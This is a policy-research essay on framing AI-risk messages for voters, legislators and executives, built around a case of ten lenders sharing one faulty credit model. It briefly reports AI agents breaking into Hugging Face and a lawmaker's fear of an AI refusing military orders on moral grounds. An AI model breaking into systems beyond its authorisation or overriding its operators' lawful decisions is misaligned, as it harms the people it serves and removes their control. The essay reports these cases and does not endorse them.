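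The difference between the two versions was statistically significant but small, at 0.06 points on the concern scale. The researchers found that it was not explained by a single victim making the risk seem easier to control. Vividness did explain it statistically, but the researchers did not assign vividness at random, as with anger in the British trial, so this explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

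The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only one set in an imagined future, while the others drew on real news reports. People can therefore find an event vivid even if it hasn't happened, provided the story has a person in it. This qualifies the finding from the dial tests that catastrophic risk needs a real example.

It also seems to conflict with the MaxDiff test, where the message about the AI therapist told a personal story and did badly. But that message was a single sentence with no named victim, and people had to judge it against three others. Readers of the longer stories had time to learn what happened to someone. A slogan may be too short for a victim's story to help much. If so, stories are better suited to speeches, articles and videos.

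### Describing a shared model

None of these studies is reported to have tested systemic risk by name. The closest themes are probably inequality and jobs. Many firms adopting AI at once can affect both, but a reader can worry about either without thinking about how systems interact. Applying the studies' results to the lending case, in which many lenders share one faulty model, is therefore an extrapolation.

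Some of what motivated people in the British trial is easy to include. The following message, about an invented borrower, describes a harm that is happening now to someone readers might care about:

"Maria needed a loan to keep her café open. Ten lenders turned her down in a week. All ten used the same faulty model, and nobody had tested what it would do to people like her. Ask your representative to vote for a stress test."

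Anger is harder to include honestly. Each lender may have acted sensibly in buying a model that worked well for others, so attacking one of them would be unfair and would suggest the wrong remedy. A better target is whoever could have seen the whole pattern, such as the developer that sold the model to all ten lenders or the supervisor that never asked how many were using it. Blaming them gives readers a reason to want the stress test. If readers blame Maria's bank instead, they will probably want a right of appeal, which would help her but leave the shared model in place.

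A slow systemic harm has another disadvantage, because people in the trial were more likely to act on harm that is already arriving. If loans become a little harder to get each year, people have no reason to sign a petition in any particular week. A campaign could give them a reason to act at a particular time by publishing new figures or waiting for a vote in the legislature, but none of the tests included this.

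The two recommended audiences would probably need different versions of the message. World Guardians care more about society than about their own prospects, so they might respond to what happens to a town when credit becomes hard to get. Tech-Positive Urbanites are unusually willing to let AI manage their money, and a warning that every lender could refuse them credit at once would make the harm feel more personal.

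Advocates could also campaign on a more popular harm and hope that the resulting rules cover systemic risk too. Trippenbach and colleagues favour this approach. They argue that anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing, independent audits, liability and transparency requirements, which would help against larger dangers. Search data provide a hint of such a spillover. The chatbot suicides that led people to search for "AI regulation" in August 2025 also raised searches for "AI extinction". But Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the process could stop at shallow measures, such as age limits.

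This approach looks weaker for systemic risk than for other catastrophes. A test of whether a chatbot is safe for children might be extended to check whether a model can help make a weapon, because both tests examine a single model. Such a test would not reveal that ten lenders rely on the same credit model, since each lender's system could pass on its own. Transparency rules would help only if they required firms to disclose which models they share. The same problem affects environmental harm, the strongest subject in the British trial. People angry about a data centre's water use may be satisfied when the company builds it elsewhere, but the move would not change the models running in it or the lenders using them.

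A better test would add Maria's story to the harms in a trial like Social Change Lab's and count signatures on a petition for the stress test. It should also ask readers why all ten lenders refused her. If many readers answer that her bank made a mistake, the message has gathered support without explaining the risk, and that support may disappear as soon as the bank apologises.

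## What has been tried with lawmakers

Lawmakers are harder to study than voters because there are fewer of them and most ignore questionnaires. The most direct evidence on how they respond to messages about AI comes from an experiment in which researchers emailed American state legislators. Experiments on other subjects, such as veterans' benefits, show how hard it is to turn a legislator's attention into support.

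### Emails to 7,300 offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, report an experiment they ran in late 2021 with an AI think tank. They emailed the offices of almost all US state legislators, about 7,300, with information about AI and an invitation to a webinar. Each office received one of six versions at random.

The six versions combined three kinds of content with two frames. Some emails contained a story, others contained expert information and a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. The economic frame was about technological competition, and the ethical frame was about AI's social and ethical effects. One story described growing competition between the United States and China, and another described how facial recognition led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. Schiff and Schiff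 measured engagement by whether someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so their size in percentage points depends on how many offices engaged with the control emails. If a hypothetical 10% had engaged, the share would have risen to 12.8% with expert information and 13.4% with a story. With about 2,400 offices for each kind of content, that 0.6-point gap could easily be due to chance, and Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

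The two frames also engaged legislators equally, regardless of party. This surprised Schiff and Schiff, because policy debates often present AI as a tool of innovation. Using the same hypothetical 10%, chance alone could produce a gap of about 1.4 points between the frames, so the study could have missed a small advantage for either one. Still, advocates apparently don't need to open with economic arguments to get a legislator's office to keep reading.

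The economic frame concerned competition in AI but included no claim that governing AI would help anyone win, so it is not quite an advantage frame. A legislator who reads about China's progress may decide that the state should regulate less. The ethical frame is closer to a risk frame, but the wrongful arrest did not arise from many systems interacting. The experiment still comes closer than any survey to the choice between advantage and protection as lawmakers face it, because they received the messages in their ordinary email.

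Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in this, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most and were the least likely to open it. The states also differ in many other ways, so staffing and inexperience may not be the causes.

If legislators opened the emails in 2021 because AI was new to them, the same emails would probably do worse now. ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a year after the experiment, "galvanized state policymakers", according to Pluribus News. By March 2026, state legislatures were considering thousands of AI bills, Axios reported in *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026).

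### What a click leaves out

A click shows that a message attracted attention, but the person who clicked may have been an aide and may have disagreed with the content. The control emails also linked to an organisation's website, which is less tempting than a news story or a fact sheet, so some of the increase in clicks could come from the more appealing links.

Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. An advocate who counted only clicks could miss this loss of support. Equal clicks also don't show that both frames shape what politicians go on to say. Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found that the public influenced federal policymakers' messages about AI only when the public discussed economics.

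Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, measured support more directly, by recording which bills legislators cosponsored. Cosponsors publicly add their names to a colleague's bill, which is a weaker commitment than a vote. The experiment involved 76 legislators in a southern state legislature and 16 bills to help veterans. For each legislator, Zelizer picked four of the bills at random and arranged a private briefing on them. He gave the briefings himself, he said in an interview with the Niskanen Center, on behalf of the legislature's Veterans Caucus, a group of members interested in the subject.

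The briefings were undramatic. One was about a scholarship that students lost if they took too many courses, and the military training courses required of future officers counted toward the limit. The handout explained the current rule, the problem, the proposed exemption and its cost of more than $200,000 a year. The only supporters it listed were the bill's sponsors.

Legislators were about 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill after a briefing on it. This was an increase of about 5 percentage points, which implies a rise from roughly 8% to 13%. The information in a briefing mattered as well as the attention it drew to the bill, because a briefing that pointed out drafting flaws in one bill made legislators less likely to cosponsor or vote for it.

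The briefings mostly persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, which moved the two sides further apart. Legislators who shared an office with someone Zelizer had briefed also became more supportive, and the effect was nearly 80% as large as that of a direct briefing. In another of his experiments, members of a bipartisan caucus discussed randomly chosen bills, and support rose most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. An advocate for AI rules may therefore gain more from a discussion among colleagues of both parties than from a series of private meetings.

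### Who brings the information

Most advocates are outsiders, who may not be able to repeat Zelizer's success. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested this in the same legislature a year later. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some legislators, and the caucus staffer gave the same information to others. Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the bills on which they had no briefing, 13.5% of those assigned to the veteran and 26.7% of those assigned to the staffer.

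By chance, the staffer's bills were more popular to begin with. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues put the staffer's effect at about 4 points and found no effect for the campaigner. They conclude that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists. This is plausible, but the campaigner was assigned only 24 legislators. A rough calculation from the raw figures gives his result a margin of error of at least 7 points, so he may have done as well as the staffer.

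Three further experiments, in which professional lobbyists in a northern state emailed legislators about money for colleges and students, are consistent with the campaigner's result. In two of them, every legislator was asked to tweet support for the funding, and some also got a one-page research report. The report did not help. In the first year, 2.9% of legislators tweeted without it and 1.4% with it, and in the next year 3.4% tweeted without it and 2.4% with it. In the last experiment, the control group heard nothing from the lobbyist, and nobody in either group tweeted.

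Camp and colleagues also review two studies of personal contact. In one, a phone call from an interest group did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have. In the other, lobbying legislators' staff worked over dinner but not in the capitol building. None of this research concerned AI, and the bills were already in progress. An outsider might have more influence when legislators know little about a subject and have not yet taken a position.

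### Briefings about extinction

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes briefing British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligent AI. Just over a third of those briefed were members of the House of Commons, and a similar share sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber. The rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

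About two dozen of the lawmakers García Martínez met, or one in three, agreed to support the campaign publicly. By doing so, they acknowledged the concern that AI could cause human extinction and called for regulation of the most advanced systems. She had heard beforehand that no lawmaker would sign such a strongly worded statement.

She got many of her meetings by sending unsolicited emails and repeated reminders, and a briefing lasted about 45 minutes. She began by showing lawmakers a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, along with its signatories, who included leading scientists and the heads of the companies building the technology. She relied on their authority, rather than opening with her own claim that AI might kill everyone, because a lawmaker would reasonably ask how a campaigner could know. Some lawmakers read down the list and remarked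 on the names ("Oh, there's even Bill Gates"). She then explained why the signatories were worried.

The rest of the pitch compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them. García Martínez also brought recent press articles and polls, including a poll in which 87% of the British public supported requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. She used phrases that a lawmaker could repeat to constituents, such as "AI is grown, not built", and ended with a clear request.

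García Martínez estimated that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. One staffer considered ChatGPT "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. Others doubted that anyone could control AI when governments had not managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. García Martínez answered that this was a reason to act before the technology was released. Several of those briefed, especially members of the Commons and their staff, welcomed the briefing because technology firms usually came to talk about AI's benefits.

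These results are a campaigner's report on her own work, with no comparison group. The one-in-three figure covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, and people who give 45 minutes to a stranger with a warning about AI are probably more receptive than their colleagues. Camp and colleagues' experiment shows how such a count can mislead. The veterans' campaigner could truthfully have reported that legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he was assigned to brief them on, but they cosponsored at least as many of the bills he was not assigned.

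Few parliamentarians would have endorsed ControlAI's statement without being asked, so the campaign almost certainly caused most of the endorsements. It is much less clear which part of the campaign was responsible. The request alone might have been enough for some lawmakers, while others might have responded to the signatories, the polls or the comparison with medicines. García Martínez also kept changing about a fifth of the pitch to see what worked, so the lawmakers did not all hear the same message. Endorsing a statement is easier for a member of Parliament than voting against their party, which nobody had asked them to do.

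The endorsements may not contradict the tests in which warnings about extinction did little to move the public. The American test ranked extinction against other harms, whereas ControlAI gave lawmakers no other subject to compare it with. A briefing on job losses might have persuaded half of them, and extinction would then be a weak message with lawmakers too.

Lawmakers also heard a much fuller argument than the public did. They saw who believed the claim, had time to raise objections, and received a specific request they had the power to grant. That request could make them feel able to make a difference, which extinction warnings rarely do for the public, although those who mentioned the suicide videos doubted that control was possible.

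ControlAI later took the same approach to the United States, where it reports having briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Some American lawmakers already use similar language. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI urged developers to slow down together to prevent "a catastrophe". The letter shows that such warnings are now acceptable from legislators who specialise in AI, but these legislators did not need to be persuaded.

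### How AI rules become partisan

García Martínez met members of several parties, and Schiff and Schiff found that Democrats and Republicans responded the same way to their frames. Such agreement may not last once legislators have a bill to vote on. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied where it ends, using a survey of state legislators and the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They published it in January 2026, but the survey, which followed the email experiment, ended in early 2022.

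In the survey, 73% of legislators, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The rest thought the benefits for innovation were tremendous and the risks manageable. The parties differed more over what to do, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Most other Republicans preferred looser oversight.

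Democrats and Republicans also differed over particular uses of AI. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% among Republicans. A Republican could therefore have clicked on the story of Robert Williams's arrest as readily as a Democrat and still opposed any limit on facial recognition.

Only 129 legislators answered, about 2% of those invited. They included around 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a difference between the parties has a margin of error of about 16 points. The gap over police use is far too large to be chance, but the parties could still differ considerably about ethical risks, where they appear to agree.

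The laws show what happened when general concern became a specific rule.

| Law | Problem that supporters stressed | Main requirement | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: risk scores used before trial | Bias, then transparency | Public access to information about the tools | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI in job interviews | Transparency and privacy | Notice and consent | Both parties |
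| Illinois, 2021: amendment on hiring | Racial bias | Reports on applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Discrimination | Testing and reporting by insurers | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several social and ethical risks | Pause on new purchases by police and schools | Some Republicans in favour |

The Idaho bill began as an attempt to keep racial bias out of software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Opponents denied that the bias existed or argued that the existing bail system was more unfair. The bill's Republican sponsor then emphasized that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and the legislature passed it unanimously. His most active ally was the trade group for bail insurers, who stood to lose business if courts released more people without bail. The group's director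 was content to leave the question of bias to academics.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI rules attract support from both parties when supporters describe a new problem, such as software that nobody can inspect, and divide the parties when supporters connect AI to an old dispute, such as racial justice. They call choosing the policy area "subsystem shopping". In Colorado, for example, supporters of limits on facial recognition combined policing with schools, which made the debate over the bill less like an ordinary fight over crime.

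The rules changed along with the wording, so the wording is not the only possible explanation. Idaho's legislators dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias, and Illinois moved from requiring that applicants be told about AI to requiring that employers report on race. Republicans may have objected to the stronger rules however they were described. The lobbying also differed. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against Colorado's insurance bill or asked for major changes, and no academics appeared. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill at its hearings, and only an industry association and one developer opposed it. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that passed, so they can't show which frames failed completely.

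A stress test for lenders that share a credit model would most resemble the Colorado insurance bill. It would impose testing on an established industry that uses AI to judge its customers, and opponents could easily turn the debate to discrimination. An advocate who wanted Republican votes might stress that nobody knows how many lenders depend on the same model. That would be a fair description if the danger is that one error spreads to every lender using the model. But if the error is racial bias, failing to mention it could produce a law that reveals which lenders share the model but does nothing about who is denied credit. Supporters of the Idaho measure made a similar compromise when they won their unanimous vote.

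Jacobson and colleagues expect such agreements to become rarer as lobbyists organise and proposals get tougher. Some of this has happened. Axios reported in March 2026 that Democratic state lawmakers were sharing draft AI bills and information about lobbying in a private group chat, and that political committees funded to oppose strict AI rules were spending record sums against state candidates who supported such rules.

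But the parties have not simply taken opposite sides. In an April memo, the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, defended state AI laws against a broad federal override and praised a Republican senator's bill for letting states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Republican senator Josh Hawley demanded answers from the company, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

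*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Rep. Min's website, describes a congressional roundtable in April where members of both parties also aired their fears. A Democrat worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. One Republican asked whether to outlaw AI-generated pornographic images of real people, and another feared that an AI system with moral objections might stop the American military from using lethal force. A warning about AI could have alarmed all three, but the last would want a rule against the kind of restraint that many safety advocates hope to build into AI systems.

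## Whether governance gives companies a competitive advantage

In the version of the advantage frame presented to executives, the argument is that a company governing its AI well will win customers' trust, get its products approved and bought sooner, have fewer expensive failures, pay less for insurance and capital, and be ready for new laws. These are separate causal claims, and a firm could gain in one of these ways but not the others.

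Profitable firms can afford auditors and careful testing, so they would tend to govern AI well even if governance earned them nothing. A survey that finds better governance at richer companies therefore can't show which caused which. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a survey of product managers, has a similar problem. The odds that a manager had adopted a given "responsible AI" practice (the industry's term for things like bias testing and documentation) were 1.9 to 4.4 times as high where leaders were committed to such work. Committed leaders may cause the practices, or well-run companies may have both. The survey also didn't measure what the companies earned.

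Most research on how companies govern AI can't establish whether governance gives them a competitive advantage. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies practice responsible AI. Of these, 106 relied mainly on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments.

### How markets might reward governance

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, explain how the promised advantage might arise. They argue that uncertainty about AI's risks stops companies from buying it, and that firms which reduce the uncertainty can attract capital, get better terms and win more contracts. Their formula for the value of an AI investment is

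risk-adjusted value = expected return − (risk aversion × variability of returns).

Suppose a project has an expected return of 10 and a variability of 8, and the investor's risk aversion is 0.5. The project is worth 10 − (0.5 × 8) = 6 to the investor. If governance costs 1 but halves the variability, the value rises to 9 − (0.5 × 4) = 7, even though the average return is lower. But if risk aversion is only 0.1, governance reduces the value from 9.2 to 8.6. Tomei and colleagues note that risk aversion is low when investors are excited about AI, so this financial argument for governance is weakest at the height of a boom.

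They describe four market mechanisms that could reward a careful firm.

| Mechanism | Reward for the firm | What it needs in order to work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Lower premiums, or cover that careless firms can't get | Ways to assess opaque models, clear liability law, losses that don't all arrive together | Owners of commercial buildings fitted new roofs to get better rates |
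| Auditing | Trust from investors and customers | Independent auditors with access to the system, agreed standards, published findings | Zoom hired outside security firms and strengthened its encryption |
| Procurement | Contracts with large buyers | Buyers with enough spending power, agreed measures of safety | NASA's suppliers met strict standards for the Apollo programme |
| Due diligence | Investment on better terms | Comparable information about firms, investors able to judge AI systems | BP's investors demanded more disclosure after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill |

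All four depend on standardised disclosure, in which firms report the same facts about their AI in the same way. Without it, an insurer or buyer can't tell a careful firm from one that only claims to be careful. Tomei and colleagues don't think market forces alone can protect society, and they want governments to help create the conditions these markets need.

Their examples illustrate the mechanisms but don't test them. None is about AI, and none compares its firm with a similar one that faced no such pressure. The BP example also raises a doubt, because investors could have examined the company's safety before the spill as well as after it.

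### Customers

The best evidence for any of the promised gains concerns trust. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which some people saw a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy. The label raised their trust in the system and their intention to use it, and a label that listed the principles behind the certificate had a larger effect than a plain one. People who had seen a labelled system also became less willing to use an unlabelled one.

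The label caused these differences, but the experiments measured intentions rather than purchases. The first experiment used 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages, about two-thirds of them living in Germany. By contrast, *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect, although seals on shopping websites have raised trust.

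People seem willing to pay for a strong enough guarantee. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak, and on average bid close to what it was worth to them in theory. The paper cautions that real labels may be unable to match such a guarantee. A label for a credit model could not, because no auditor can promise that the model will never misjudge an applicant.

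A label also has to reach people who won't look for it. In the American Marketing Association's interview *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), a researcher who studied seller badges on an online platform says that fewer than 1% of buyers looked at the detailed ratings on sellers' profile pages. Putting better information into the badge itself worked. The interview also raises the possibility that certification concentrates sales on large sellers. If AI labels did the same, the advantage would go mostly to firms that were already large.

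A label that a lender earned by testing one model would not cover the danger of lenders sharing the same model, and a borrower who gets a loan has little reason to care about that danger.

### Approval, procurement and new laws

The case for faster approval rests largely on analogy. Tomei and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process, which speeds up approval for a medical device if its maker shows it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They suggest that AI firms that met agreed safety benchmarks could similarly win contracts more easily. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show how much time an AI company would save, or whether the saving would cover the cost of meeting the benchmarks.

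Procurement rules can change what suppliers do. The US Department of Defense, with a budget of $916 billion, can require suppliers to meet security standards before they bid. But a standard gives a company an advantage only while some rivals can't meet it, and Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of compliance keeps some firms out. A large company may welcome that, but its advantage would then come from being able to afford compliance rather than from having safer AI.

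Being ready for regulation is valuable if the regulation arrives. Suppose preparing now would cost a lender 40% as much as rushing to comply after a law passes. Preparing is then cheaper on average if the chance of the law passing is above 40%. An executive who hears this argument may notice that the lender could instead lobby against the law to bring that chance below 40%.

The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed suggest that law changes company behaviour. Practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere and often attributed this to EU rules, especially on privacy. In one study, German firms had formal requirements for explaining their models, partly because of regulation and partly because clients asked for them. These findings are evidence that rules and customers lead firms to govern AI, but they don't show that firms that prepared early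 did better than those that waited. Some of the preparation was also inadequate. Companies in finance, recruitment and health care listed fairness testing as a requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

### Failures and what they cost

A serious failure can be ruinous. Tomei and colleagues report that the Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP $65 billion in clean-up and settlements, and that its market value fell by 55%. Figures like these appeal to executives because the losses are large and already expressed in money. But a company deciding whether to buy a safeguard also needs to know how likely the failure is and how much the safeguard reduces that likelihood.

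Records of AI incidents in finance are too poor to show how often systems fail or whether better-governed firms have fewer failures. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of regulators' websites for financial incidents involving AI since 2010. The search found 20 trading errors attributed to AI-driven systems, none of which appeared in four well-known databases of AI incidents. To have enough data to work with, the paper generated 2,999 artificial cases from these 20. Artificial cases can help in designing a reporting system, but they add no information about real failure rates, at better-governed firms or elsewhere.

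Preventing ordinary failures that cost the firm itself money is still a good reason to govern AI. If a lender's model wrongly refuses sound applicants, the lender loses their business, and testing the model can win it back. The lender can check for this by having staff review a sample of refusals and count the mistakes, without needing national statistics.

### Insurance and capital

Insurance looks like the most promising mechanism because insurers put a price on risk. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, expresses hope for a market in which premiums depend on specific safety practices and insurers refuse to cover unsafe designs. It also reports that cyber insurers have struggled to find out which security controls reduce risk, despite increasingly detailed questionnaires. If an insurer can't tell which safeguards work, it can't fairly charge less to the firms that have them.

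A market for AI insurance exists. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations, and claimed to provide cover in just over half of those. The comparison relies mainly on public materials such as product pages, so the policies may pay out less often than it suggests.

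Some insurers make governance a condition of cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its cover, worth up to $50 million, to an audit, and insurers that cover employment claims have begun to demand documented controls on bias. A company that governs well may therefore get cover that a careless one can't. Leung and colleagues coded what insurers cover, not what they charge, so their coding doesn't show whether such a company also pays less.

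Insurers are willing to cover some AI risks, but not systemic ones. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses building up across many policyholders because they all depend on one model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 lenders, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If their failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will see more than 20 in fewer than one year in a hundred. If all the lenders use one model that fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but only the unrelated failures are easy to insure, because their yearly total is much more predictable.

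Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers when insurance makes policyholders safer instead of merely compensating them. Insurance also creates moral hazard, where a company takes less care because someone else will pay, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's audits, conditions and safety research outweigh that effect. Trout thinks insurance adds the most for catastrophes that hurt people other than the product's buyers, because bystanders can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. He doesn't expect the market to provide this insurance by itself, so he proposes that the law require the main AI developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from a specialised insurer they own jointly. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from such a law, though he says the company did not fund his research.

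Catastrophe bonds could take over some of an insurer's exposure. Investors who buy them lose money if a specified disaster happens, which spreads the loss across capital markets. Tomei and colleagues suggest them for AI incidents that affect a whole society. The bonds would help insurers survive a failure of the shared credit model but would not prevent it.

The claim about cheaper capital depends on investors acting on what they learn. Tomei and colleagues cite 1,395 investors, managing $59 trillion, who have endorsed principles for responsible investment. Endorsing them commits an investor to consider information such as a firm's environmental record, but not to offer a lower interest rate to a lender that tests its credit model. The figure doesn't show how many investors would do so.

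### Ten lenders and one safeguard

The business case is weakest where most of a safeguard's benefit goes to other firms. Suppose ten lenders use the same credit model, and one considers paying staff to review refusals by hand whenever the model's behaviour suddenly changes. This would cost the lender 4 million a year and save it 1 million by keeping good customers it would otherwise turn away. It would also keep open local businesses that owe money to all ten lenders, cutting the lenders' combined losses by 20 million, or 2 million each.

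The lender's own benefit is 1 + 2 = 3, which is less than the cost of 4, so it declines. The ten lenders together would have gained 21 for the same cost, not counting the gain to borrowers. The lender has calculated its own interest accurately, so a clearer explanation of the risk wouldn't change the numbers.

Customers' trust could give a lender a reason to adopt the safeguard first, but only until its rivals copy it. If that trust is worth 2 a year, the lender's benefit rises from 3 to 5, which exceeds the cost of 4, so it goes ahead. If its rivals then do the same, customers no longer have a reason to prefer it, and its own safeguard again brings it 3 for a cost of 4. The lender is better off if all ten keep their safeguards than if none does, but it would do better still by dropping its own while the other nine kept theirs. A lender that expects to be copied quickly may never adopt the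 safeguard.

Tomei and colleagues see copying as a strength of the market approach, because rivals who observe the benefits of reducing risk will follow and the whole industry will become safer. But copying removes a firm's reason to reduce risk if it leaves the firm with too little of the benefit to cover its costs.

Reports from inside companies suggest that competition often discourages this kind of spending. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, responsible AI work lost out to other AI development. Start-ups found it especially hard to make room for it. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, also links competitive pressure to less time for governance, and notes that a company can have a strong framework on paper but follow it poorly under pressure. These studies mostly record practitioners' experiences, so they can't measure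 how much of the neglect competition caused, but they fit the example better than the promise of a general advantage.

### How the numbers could change

The simplest answer is a rule that applies to every lender. If the law makes all ten lenders adopt the safeguard, and each adoption cuts shared losses by another 20, every lender pays 4 and receives 1 + 20 = 21. Each gains 17, but none gains an advantage over the others. So executives can have good commercial reasons to support a rule requiring a safeguard they wouldn't adopt alone. They may still oppose the rule if they think they can get an exemption, or if lenders abroad would avoid the cost.

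Liability changes firms' incentives without requiring them to take specific measures. If a court would make the lender pay for the losses its failure causes the other nine, the safeguard saves it the full 21, so it adopts the safeguard. This requires someone to prove which lender caused which loss, which is difficult when ten lenders made the same mistake in the same week. The lender also has to be able to pay. Suppose the 20 represents a 1% chance of a loss of 2,000, and the lender is worth 100. It can't lose more than 100 whatever the court orders, so removing that chance is worth at most 1 to it. With the 1 it saves in customers, the safeguard is worth at most 2 to the lender, so it declines. Trout lists this problem, which lawyers call judgment-proofness, among the distortions that compulsory insurance might correct.

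Customers could also punish a lender for lacking the safeguard, even after they have stopped rewarding others for having it. If dropping it costs a lender 2 in lost business, the safeguard is worth 3 + 2 = 5 to each of the ten, and they all keep it. De Almeida and colleagues give this idea some support: they found that a labelled AI system makes people less willing to use an unlabelled one. This is the best reply that doesn't need a government, because the penalty for lacking the safeguard can remain after every lender has adopted it. But it depends on a label that covers the shared danger, customers who notice when the label is missing, and enough lenders adopting it in the first place.

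### Profit, conscience and the company's mission

According to Deng and colleagues, many practitioners appeal to long-term profit and reputation to convince their leaders to fund responsible AI. They also report that the work is usually short of money and staff. The argument hasn't solved that problem, though budgets might have been smaller without it.

*The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) examines how employees persuade managers to act on social issues such as poverty and the environment. It concludes that moral language works best, especially when it fits the organisation's values or mission, and that it works by making managers expect to feel guilty if they do nothing.

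The individual studies are less clear than that conclusion. *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money*, an article from Michigan Ross, the business school where Mayer taught, describes three of the four. In a survey of 141 working adults, those who had raised a social issue reported the most success when they tied moral arguments to the company's mission. In a survey of 88 pairs of employees and managers, moral language that fitted the mission was associated with more support from managers, while economic language, or moral language alone, was less effective. But 170 people who imagined being supervisors at a manufacturing company found an employee's economic case for green technology more persuasive than a moral one.

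The surveys cover real requests, but the employees chose their own arguments. If an employee can honestly say that a proposal fits the company's mission, managers would probably like it anyway. The experiment avoids that problem, but its participants weren't necessarily managers and had no budget to protect. Mayer suggests that they may have answered according to how they thought managers ought to decide. It would therefore be unwise to tell employees to drop the business case. The studies also give employees little reason to use moral language unconnected to the company's stated values.

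For the shared credit model, a risk officer might say, "We promise to judge every applicant fairly. Right now we can't tell a good applicant why ten lenders refused her." The officer would be appealing to a commitment the lender has already made, without claiming that the safeguard will pay for itself. However, none of the studies was about AI, and all of them concerned employees speaking to their own managers. An outside campaigner who said the same thing might be received less warmly, as the veterans' campaigner appeared to be by state legislators.

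A business case can also put off people other than the executives it is meant for. *The business case for diversity backfires* (Georgeac and Rattan, 2023) compared two reasons companies give for valuing diversity. The business case is that diversity improves performance, and the fairness case is that it is right. Over 80% of the 500 largest American companies make the business case, which is by far the more common of the two, according to London Business School's *The business case for diversity is backfiring*.

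In experiments with LGBTQ+ professionals, women in science and technology, and African American students, those who read the business case expected to feel less at home at the company than those who read the fairness case. African American students who read the business case also expected to feel less at home than those who were given no reason. Georgeac and Rattan attribute this to a fear of being judged through stereotypes, which they found among the women in science and technology.

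That explanation doesn't transfer easily to AI. An engineer who reads that safety is good for business has no obvious reason to expect stereotyping, and the experiments tested possible recruits, not executives deciding what to fund. The result may carry over better to the people whom a safeguard protects. A borrower from a minority group who reads that a lender checks its model for bias "because fairness drives growth" could reasonably wonder whether the checks will stop when growth no longer depends on fairness. This is an inference, but a company can easily act on it by discussing costs and savings in the boardroom and telling the public that it tests the model because people deserve a fair decision.

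### What to ask a company for

An advocate who uses the advantage frame can credibly ask a company to pay for measures that benefit it. For example, a lender can test its model on its own applicants, keep a record of errors, find out which outside models it depends on, and plan how to keep lending if one of them fails. It can also seek a certificate where customers or insurers look for one. These requests are credible even without a large trust premium, because the lender keeps most of the savings.

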